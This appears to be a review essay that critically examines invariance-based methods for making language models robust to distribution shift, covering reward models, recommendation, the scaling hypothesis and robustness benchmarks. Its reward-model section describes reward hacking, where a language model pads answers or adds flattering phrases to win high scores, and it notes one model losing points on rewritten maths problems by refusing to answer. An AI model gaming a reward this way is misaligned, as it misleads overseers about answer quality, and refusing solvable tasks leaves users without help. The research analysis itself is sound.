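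For instance, a model may have to judge which of two chatbots gave the better response. If it relies mostly on position, it picks the first response in both examples of a pair and is right in only one. Du and colleagues keep a pair if the model answers at least one example correctly, gives similar answers to both, and assigns a low probability to the correct answer it missed. They group the pairs by what the representations have in common, and GPT-4 describes the pattern in each group. They then add a line to the prompt stating that this pattern is irrelevant to the task.

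Du and colleagues tested this on two models with 13 billion parameters and report better generalization and safety. Sun and colleagues later switched to rewriting the data because a prompt does not change the model's weights.

Du and colleagues define a bias as a relation that changes from one dataset to another, but they look for it in one model's representations of one dataset, which cannot show that the relation changes. A model that overlooks the word "not" would represent "the film is good" and "the film is not good" alike, classify both as positive and get one right. The pair could pass all of the method's filters even though the model has only misread a sentence.

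### Gradients that agree across subjects

Cheng uses school and professional subjects as environments. GPT-4.5 extracted the logical structure of reasoning problems and wrote four versions of each, about mathematics, medicine, law and science. Cheng then trained a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, on the resulting 39,000 sets of four problems with worked solutions. Cheng assumes that training on versions with the same logic should change the model's weights in the same direction, and that differences in direction between subjects are a sign of a shortcut.

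For each weight $d$, the method computes the average gradient over the four subjects and its variance $V_d$. It then multiplies the average by

$$M_d = \exp(-\tau V_d), \qquad \tau = 0.5.$$

If the four gradients are 1, 1, 1 and 1, the variance is 0 and the update stays the same. If they are 3, −1, 1 and 1, the average is still 1, but the variance is 2 and the method shrinks the update to 0.37.

How much the method shrinks updates depends on the scale of the gradients. The method computes the shrinkage factor for matrices with $4096 \times 4096$ entries, or about 16.8 million. If the gradient of such a matrix has length 1 in every subject, the variances of its entries across subjects add up to at most 1. At most ten entries could then have a variance of 0.1 or more, and the method would shrink the updates to all other entries by less than 5%. It can have a substantial effect only if the gradients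 are much larger or are rescaled first.

Cheng also trained the same model with IRM and V-REx, using the four subjects as environments. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent on four reasoning benchmarks. Pareto-GS is another way of combining conflicting gradients.

| Training | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 | 58.4 |
| IRM | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 | 60.8 |
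| V-REx | 69.8 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 61.3 |
| Pareto-GS | 73.2 | 69.3 | 76.5 | 65.8 |
| Four subjects, gradients simply averaged | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 | – |
| Cheng's method | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 | 71.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning and averaged gradients should score nearly the same, because by Cheng's description both use all four versions of each problem and neither treats disagreement specially. Yet their scores differ by 8 to 10 points. Training on a single subject scored 65.8% on ARB, close to the ordinary result. If averaging is the right comparison, Cheng's factor adds about four points rather than the 12 to 14 that the paper emphasizes, and IRM and V-REx do worse than using no invariance method.

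The ARB test also contains less new material than it seems to. Cheng withheld ARB's law and biology problems from training, but law is one of the four subjects and the science problems include biology.

Cheng's other evidence is that the model's internal representations of the four versions became more alike, with their variance falling from 0.142 to 0.031. This variance also depends on the scale of the representations, so halving every number in them would cut it to a quarter without making the model treat the versions any more alike.

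In *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply IRM to correcting single facts in models that process both images and text. Their environments are the prompts in which a corrected fact might matter. For example, a model that learns how a mirror works from a picture of a tabby cat should apply this to a dog in front of a mirror, but not to a question about counting. They penalize edits whose effect varies with the environment, and separately penalize changes to answers to unrelated questions.

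### Preferences in recommendation

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference copy, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

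Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, use DPO to recommend films, books and businesses. They worry about temporary conditions that affect many purchases at once. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, people bought more medical supplies and fitness equipment, so a model might learn that a taste for one predicts a taste for the other.

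CausalDPO infers the environments by grouping training examples according to the model's internal representations. It assumes that a user's real preferences do not depend on the group, and penalizes the model for scoring preferred items differently across groups. But as with V-REx, a difference in scores can be legitimate. People who always watch the next film in a series are easier to predict than people with varied tastes, and the penalty treats this difference as a bias.

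Inferring groups from the data also requires an assumption about which differences are spurious, as Lin and colleagues' impossibility result implies. Zhao and colleagues found that their groups roughly followed item popularity in one dataset and time in another. These were also the properties that changed in the corresponding tests.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B on four shifts. For three of them, the table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct item was among the model's top ten recommendations. On the fourth, which combined changes in popularity and time on Yelp, CausalDPO scored 0.53, compared with 0.51 for the best earlier method.

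| Shift | Best earlier method | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning and DPO | CausalDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item popularity (Yelp) | 1.02 | 1.47 | – | 1.53 |
| Time (MovieLens) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Items shown to users (Book-Crossing) | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

On Yelp, fine-tuning alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement over earlier methods. On the other two datasets, ordinary DPO made the fine-tuned model worse, while CausalDPO made it better, which supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that DPO can amplify misleading correlations. However, CausalDPO's advantage over fine-tuning alone was small. On MovieLens, it was about six more hits per 10,000 attempts, and only three in their own comparison of the training stages, where CausalDPO scored 0.58.

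### Reward models that ignore length and flattery

Many developers train a reward model to score answers. It learns from pairs of answers that people have compared, modeling the probability that people prefer answer $A_1$ to $A_2$ as $\sigma(r(A_1) - r(A_2))$, where $r$ is the score. The developers then train a language model to write answers that score well. If people tended to prefer the longer answer, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model will then pad its answers. Here the training itself causes the distribution shift, because it pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers, including kinds that were rare in the original comparisons.

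Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply Veitch and colleagues' counterfactual invariance to this problem. They sort answers into bins by a cue such as length, treat the bins as environments, and add a penalty that makes the distribution of scores similar across bins. One version compares all answers across bins, while a conditional version compares preferred answers only with preferred ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

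In one test, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained Llama-3 8B with the resulting reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of the questions. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional one to 19.78%.

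Kaur and colleagues' theory predicts this order. The label determined where the phrase went, so the right condition is independence given the label. A reward model that scored only correctness would give higher average scores to answers with the phrase, since 80% of them were the better answer, and the unconditional penalty would penalize this difference. The test provides little evidence about harmful flattery, because the user in these prompts suggested the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" was true.

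The conditional penalty was not always better. When Wang and colleagues made every positive film review in a dataset mention a particular topic, the conditional penalty reduced the bias but also lowered average accuracy from about 74% to 61% on reviews without the topic and to 58% on reviews with it. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on both groups to about 88%.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) start from a graph of how the data are generated. They assume that if other people wrote and judged the answers, the relation between an answer's real qualities and its reward would stay the same, while the relation between style and reward might change. They treat these imagined repetitions of the data collection as their environments.

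To enforce this, they have Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite answers to make one quality better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. They also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. This teaches the model that a difference in style alone should not affect the score, without anyone having to name the misleading cues.

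With Gemma-2-9B as the reward model, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 81.22% to 87.84%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 82.54%. Part of the gain comes from Gemini's ability to identify what makes an answer good. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B did the rewriting, accuracy was 85.15%.

Srivastava and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of several answers, and GPT-4 compared the chosen answers. Against an ordinary reward model, theirs won 28% and lost 14% of comparisons when choosing among four answers, and won 45% and lost 22% when choosing among 32. In both cases, it won about 67% of the comparisons that were not ties, so choosing among more answers mainly reduced the number of ties, although they present the results as a growing advantage.

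Other methods start from cues that a reward model is known or found to use. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, and corrects for them when the model scores an answer. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) penalizes reliance on several cues at once. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the model's representation into causal and non-causal parts and reports that scores for mathematical answers then depend less on length.

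*RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies the cues a particular reward model uses. It then inserts a cue into the rejected answer of each pair, leaves the preferred answer unchanged, and trains the reward model on these pairs. If the cue appears mostly in rejected answers, the model can overcorrect and learn to penalize it, which is a new shortcut. For example, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some reward models whose developers had curated the data against wordiness came to prefer short wrong answers to longer correct ones.

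### Invariance as an explanation

A paper can also use invariance to explain a result without testing that explanation. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026), for example, fine-tuned models on written reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.2% on general reasoning benchmarks after training on mathematics examples with wrong answers, compared with 51.4% after training on examples with correct ones. Its accuracy on mathematics was about 53.5% either way. Across five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, general reasoning scores were on average 12 percentage points higher after training on wrong examples than on correct ones.

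Tian and colleagues suggest that each type of error acts as an IRM environment, so that a model has to learn features that are stable across error types. However, they used ordinary training on the pooled examples, without the IRM penalty that Grunenwald and colleagues used to train text classifiers. Ordinary training does not require one rule to be best for every type of error.

The distribution of errors does not fit the explanation well. Of the 3,660 wrong mathematical examples, 2,599 (71%) fall into a single category. In a second training set, drawn from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the largest category contains only 47%. If variety were the reason, the second set should help more, but its average advantage on the unfamiliar subject, mathematics, was only two points. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

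Tian and colleagues also offer the simpler explanation that models fit wrong examples more slowly and therefore overfit less. Their resulting training method relies on this by giving more weight to examples on which the loss has fallen little since the previous pass through the data, and it ignores error types. One could test the IRM explanation by keeping the number and difficulty of the wrong examples fixed and varying only how many types of error they contain.

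### Tests that other people built

For most of these methods, the researchers who developed the method also created or chose the shift used to test it. Three have results on benchmarks that other people designed to be difficult or to expose shortcuts. ReClor has an official set of hard questions, and reWordBench changes the wording or format of reward-model tests in 23 ways that preserve the meaning. reWordBench had not been released, so Srivastava and colleagues recreated it from its description with advice from its makers. The table gives gains in percentage points.

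| Method | Model | Test | Gain over ordinary training | Gain over closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten data (Sun and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | HANS | 2.9 | 2.2 (Razor) |
| Rewritten data (Sun and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | PAWS | 3.1 | 3.4 (Razor) |
| Gradient agreement (Cheng) | LLaMA-2-7B | ReClor, hard questions | 11.8 | 3.7 (averaged gradients) |
| Rewritten answers (Srivastava and colleagues) | Gemma-2-9B | reWordBench | 7.9 | 3.2 (RRM) |

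Razor is an earlier debiasing method that requires the biases to be known in advance. The reWordBench figures are from the version in which Gemma-3-27B did the rewriting.

The gains over the closest baseline are all between two and four points, far less than the 73-point reduction in the use of an inserted phrase, although the two measures are not directly comparable. The gains over ordinary training are larger, partly because of the extra data that a stronger model wrote, which could help without any invariance.

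Two further results involve changes that the researchers did not create. The MovieLens test used each person's most recent ratings, so any change in taste was real, and CausalDPO's gain was tiny. Wang and colleagues used a test from Anthropic researchers that asks, for example, whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should get priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect of these attributes on the model's decisions fell from 0.121 with an ordinary reward model to 0.058 with the unconditional penalty. This directly shows that the model relies less on the attributes, but the test does not measure whether its decisions became more accurate.

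The models in these tests had between 2 and 13 billion parameters, and no two methods were tested with both the same training data and the same test. Only Cheng compared its method with IRM and V-REx, so it is unknown whether the newer methods improve on these older penalties for reward models and recommendation.

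## Scale, varied contexts and the need for explicit invariance

Leading language models are much larger than the models in these fine-tuning tests and learn from far more text, which may make special methods unnecessary. On this view, which Lopez-Paz calls the scaling hypothesis, a large enough corpus contains every correlation in every environment, so ordinary training finds the stable relations because the unstable ones fail somewhere in the data.

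### What the scaling view requires

If a corpus pools text from many environments, the best prediction of $y$ from an input $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{e} P(e \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, e).$$

This is an average of the best predictions in each environment $e$, weighted by how likely the input is to come from that environment. If the whole input has the same relation to the label in every environment, the weights make no difference and the best predictor is already invariant. For example, the pixels of a clear photograph determine whether it shows a cow, whichever country it comes from. A model that uses a shortcut in this case has not yet learned the best predictor.

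For a real language model to get there by ordinary training, four conditions have to hold.

1. The corpus contains enough text in which each misleading cue fails.
2. The input contains what settles the answer, or at least reveals the environment. Otherwise the prediction depends on the mix of sources in the corpus.
3. Training finds the stable relation. A model could also learn the cue and memorize the exceptions, like the cow classifier.
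4. New inputs are similar enough to the corpus for the learned relation to carry over.

No corpus can show every cue under every condition, since 30 yes-or-no cues can combine in more than a billion ways. A weaker requirement is that each cue fail often enough for the model to stop relying on it. Performance on unseen combinations then depends on how the model generalizes, which more data of the same kind may not determine. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024) bases its argument partly on this problem. Unless the training data cover all possible sequences, different models can have the same likelihood even with infinite data. Lopez-Paz gives the example of a network that adds three-digit binary numbers perfectly but may fail on four digits, because a table of sums fits the training data as well as the rule for carrying does.

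Scale could also help by making a model read better, since a cue is most useful to a model that reads imperfectly. A model that reads better should rely on the cue less, even if its corpus is just as biased. Gui and Ji rely on a similar idea when they assume that a large pretrained model can identify the events in a question almost without bias.

### Likelihood and truth

Lopez-Paz disputes the scaling view in an essay dated December 2, 2026. Language models learn mainly by maximizing likelihood, the probability they assign to their training text. He argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, because improbable things happen every day, such as someone winning the lottery, and a falsehood becomes probable if the training text repeats it often enough.

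His example of a repeated falsehood is "The capital of France is Berlin". Suppose one source prints this a million times, while 99 other sources each print the correct sentence 1,000 times. About 91% of the sentences name Berlin, but 99% of the sources name Paris. A model that learns only from the pooled sentences would favour Berlin, whereas someone who checks which claim holds across sources would choose Paris.

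Likelihood can also rank models differently from accuracy. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.49 on each of two yes-or-no questions. It gets both wrong, with an average log loss of 0.71. A second model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.01, so it gets one right, but its average log loss is 2.64.

The argument about rare events is weaker than the argument about repetition, because a model can assign a disease a low probability in general and still assign it a high one when the prompt includes a positive test. A defender of scaling could reply to the argument about repetition that a large model learns which sources are reliable, since this helps it predict what each will print. Invariance does not guarantee truth either, since a mistake that every encyclopedia has copied is invariant across encyclopedias. Lopez-Paz also accepts that there is no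 general recipe for choosing the environments.

His reply to the scaling view is that new environments keep arising, so people always use models partly outside the training distribution. This is a good objection to the claim that a corpus can cover everything. It does not show that explicit invariance would do better, because a relation that held in every known environment can also fail in a new one. Showing that explicit invariance does better would take evidence that searching for stable relations helps more with new cases than adding data does.

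### Looking for what answers share

Lopez-Paz proposes to look for invariance when a model answers a question, with the context of the question as the environment.

1. The model receives a question.
2. It lists perspectives or irrelevant factors that could change its answer, and turns each into a prompt.
3. It answers the question separately in each of these contexts, with its reasoning if possible.
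4. It compares the answers and extracts what they have in common. If they share nothing, it should decline to answer.
5. Optionally, the developers fine-tune the model on the question and the shared answer.

This differs from majority voting, also known as self-consistency, in which a model answers the same prompt many times and the most frequent answer wins. Voting reduces random variation, but it cannot remove a bias that comes from the prompt. If the wording leads the model to a wrong answer 70% of the time, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win.

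Suppose someone asks what a patient with tiredness and joint pain should do next. In ten answers to the same prompt, the model suggests arthritis seven times and iron overload three times, so a majority vote selects arthritis. Under the new procedure, the model might answer as a rheumatologist who suggests arthritis, a hematologist who suggests iron overload and an endocrinologist who suggests a thyroid disorder. All three answers include a test of the patient's iron levels, so the procedure would keep the test and leave the diagnosis open.

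The contexts must be ones that should not affect the answer. The legal age for buying alcohol differs between countries, so if the model answers for several countries, the procedure will discard every correct answer. The solution is to name the country in the question, which follows Lopez-Paz's principle of framing a question so that its answer is the same across situations. He also warns that with too many contexts, the shared answer may become uninformative. In the medical example, it might be reduced to "see a doctor".

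He thinks this could work better than IRM because a label contains little information about how a classifier reached it, while a language model can write out its reasoning. If a model writes that it doesn't recognize a bird but sees water, so it guesses "waterbird", the shortcut is visible. This depends on the written reasoning being faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness can't be assumed, because random reasoning often left accuracy almost unchanged in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

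The contexts also all come from one model. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of questions in each of five contexts. If the errors were independent, all five answers would be wrong on only 0.03% of questions. But if half the errors come from mistakes in the training corpus that affect every context, all five will be wrong on at least 10%. Fine-tuning on the shared answers could then reinforce these mistakes. Lopez-Paz suggests using other models, retrieved documents or real experiments to catch them. He presents the procedure as a sketch and doesn't test it, so it is unknown whether the procedure beats majority voting with the same compute.

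### Training a model to use its context

The idea of treating context as an environment comes from an earlier paper that Lopez-Paz co-wrote. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, used it in the opposite way, to help a model adapt to its environment instead of removing the environment's influence. Their method, in-context risk minimization (ICRM), trains a network on sequences of examples that all come from one environment. The network predicts each label from the current input and the earlier inputs in the sequence:

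$$y_i \approx h(x_i;\, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The network never receives the labels of the earlier inputs, so at test time it needs only unlabelled examples from the new environment. In handwriting recognition, for instance, other characters written by the same person can help it classify an ambiguous one.

The table gives average accuracy in new environments, in percent. For the last column, the researchers mixed examples from different environments in each training sequence.

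| Task | Environment | ERM | ICRM, no earlier images | ICRM, 100 earlier images | Mixed training, 100 earlier images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | writer | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 80.9 |
| Rotated digits | angle | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.2 | 92.7 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | hospital | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| Objects in degraded photographs | type of damage | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.3 |

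The handwriting results support the idea well. The network improved only when it had earlier images, and much more when each training sequence came from a single writer. The gain on the tissue slides was larger but must have another cause, because it appeared even without earlier images and with mixed training sequences. The type of network doesn't explain it either, since the same network trained without context scored 50.1%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that learning to find relevant images in a sequence also improves the features a network extracts from a single image.

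Gupta and colleagues prove that with a long enough context from a familiar environment, ICRM matches the best predictor for that environment. Their guarantee for new environments is narrower. It covers a simple model with normally distributed features, and requires the new environment to be closer to one of the training environments than to any training environment with its two labels swapped. Unlabelled slides from a new hospital may form two clusters, but there is no way to tell from them which cluster contains the tumours if the usual relation between features and labels has reversed. Gupta and colleagues also warn that a model could use context to find and rely on a spurious correlation that predicts well in one environment.

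### Names, wording and irrelevant details

The scaling view predicts that larger models are less easily misled by changes that do not affect the answer. A common test adds an irrelevant sentence to a mathematics problem. In an example from *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), the problem asks for Jessica's age and gives enough information to work it out. The added sentence is about the age of another person's father 20 years ago.

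Stronger models are now mostly unaffected by such additions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on 100 school mathematics problems and found that irrelevant context made only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapse. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) added up to five unrelated medical reports to a chest X-ray. GPT-5's score fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85, while general-purpose open models were the most sensitive.

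In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, in 13 ways. Some versions replaced words with opposites or coded terms and explained the substitution. Others reversed the text or arranged its letters in a grid. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, compared with 47% and 53% for two smaller open models. All the models handled the word substitutions, the versions closest to a change of names, fairly well. Reversing or rearranging the text caused much larger losses in the open models, but this tests whether a model can decode text, not whether it uses a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer.

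Changing the setting of a problem has a larger effect. *From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retells AIME problems as stories, for example about parts of an energy system, without changing the mathematics. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-5 and four sizes of Qwen3, with parameter counts in billions (B).

| Model | 2024 problems, original | 2024 problems, story | 2025 problems, original | 2025 problems, story |
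|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.4 | 52.5 | 64.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 | 61.5 | 64.6 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 | 64.6 | 72.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.2 | 67.9 | 70.0 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 80.0 |

The drop was smaller for the largest Qwen3 model than for the smallest, though it did not shrink steadily with model size. GPT-5's drops amount to only two and three problems out of 30. Some of the loss may also come from models having seen the original problems in training. Cao and colleagues found that most errors came from turning the story into the wrong mathematical problem. Fine-tuning on stories narrowed but did not close the gap.

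### Gains, losses and advice

Reasoning training seems to matter as well as size. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made almost the same choices whatever the order of the options and whether the prompt described them as gains or losses, while conversational models were sensitive to both. In a comparison of open models that differed in their training, the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational models, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models.

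The effect can be very large in models that answer without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested six such models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the prompt described the outcomes as losses.

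A model can calculate the expected payoff of a gamble, but many questions about real decisions can't be answered this way. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on medical, financial, legal and career decisions. One version of a prompt might give a 60% chance of success, and the other a 40% chance of not succeeding. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and their answers differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases. The figure was 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 29.2% for GPT-4.1-mini, an older model without reasoning training.

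Almost all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases switched between "yes" and "no". In a smaller test with three models, rewriting the probabilities in one standard form reduced the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%. Like replacing names with letters, this works because someone has decided in advance which differences in wording should not matter.

A model can also pass a well-known test and still show the bias elsewhere. According to *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect unless the prompt named the experiment. The model may have learned the expected result of such an experiment and reproduced it.

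### When the expected answer is wrong

*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tests frontier models for a content shortcut using invented reports from 12 laboratories. In the scenario, a copying accident has reversed all the results in some laboratories' records, and the model must work out which ones. If two laboratories ran the same experiment and report results in the same direction, either both records are reversed or neither is. If they report opposite directions, exactly one is reversed.

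Each case has 24 such constraints, including the known status of two laboratories. The best answer satisfies 23. A second answer satisfies only 22 but fits expected biology better. The prompt allows only one inconsistency, so the second answer is wrong. Zeevi and colleagues created a neutral version by reversing both laboratories' reports on selected experiments, which removed the biological preference without changing the logic.

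The table shows the percentage of 48 cases in which each model found the best answer. The last column is for the version in which biology favours the wrong answer, when the prompt also includes a request to put the problem in formal terms and a sentence explaining that two laboratories performed each experiment.

| Model | Constraints stated directly | Biology favours wrong answer | Biology neutral | Biology favours wrong answer, with guidance |
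|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 | 65 | 77 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73 | 27 | 60 | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 13 | 31 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96 | 27 | 79 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 31 | 79 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 0 | 69 | 63 |

Claude Opus 5 chose the biologically expected answer in 34 of the 48 cases where biology favoured it, but in only one neutral case. The two versions have the same logic and nearly the same text, so task difficulty cannot explain the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected, and its change from 65% to 77% was not statistically significant. The effect can also occur in a capable model, since Claude Opus 5 solved almost every case when given the constraints directly or the extra guidance.

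Stating the constraints directly resembles what CAPT does when it replaces events with letters. In both cases, part of the task is done for the model, and here the reports that belong together have already been grouped. The test is also limited because GPT-5.6 Sol helped write the experiments and proposed the expected results, which nobody checked independently, and because each model saw each version of a case only once. In real research, knowing what usually happens is often good evidence, and Zeevi and colleagues do not claim that following the constraints is always more scientific.

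Other studies find shortcuts in recent models, mostly on harder or less familiar tasks. In *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), GPT-5.2 tended to choose items with higher numbers in complex biology problems, even when the evidence did not support them. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed a wrong hint in all 12 cases under one wording of an arithmetic task and in none of four under another, though these samples are too small to give reliable rates.

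Names can still mislead models acting as agents when they choose among software tools. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) reports results on a benchmark that shuffles tool names but leaves the descriptions in place, so a model that chooses by name can pick the wrong tool. Neutral names force the model to use the descriptions.

These tests fit a limited version of the scaling view. Frontier models have largely stopped relying on some easily exposed shortcuts, such as irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems. Training text contains mathematics problems with all kinds of names and settings, but probably few reports of familiar biological effects being reversed. This could explain why biological expectations still mislead models that handle changed wording well. This explanation is a guess, because the studies used different models and tasks, and none varied only the training corpus.

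The fact that shortcuts remain does not prove that explicit invariance would remove them. Zeevi and colleagues' task would be a good first test for Lopez-Paz's procedure. If the model proposed only the perspectives of different kinds of biologist, all its answers might share the same wrong expectation, and the procedure would keep that expectation. To avoid this, the model would need to propose at least one context in which the direction of each effect is arbitrary, without anyone telling it that biology is the misleading cue.
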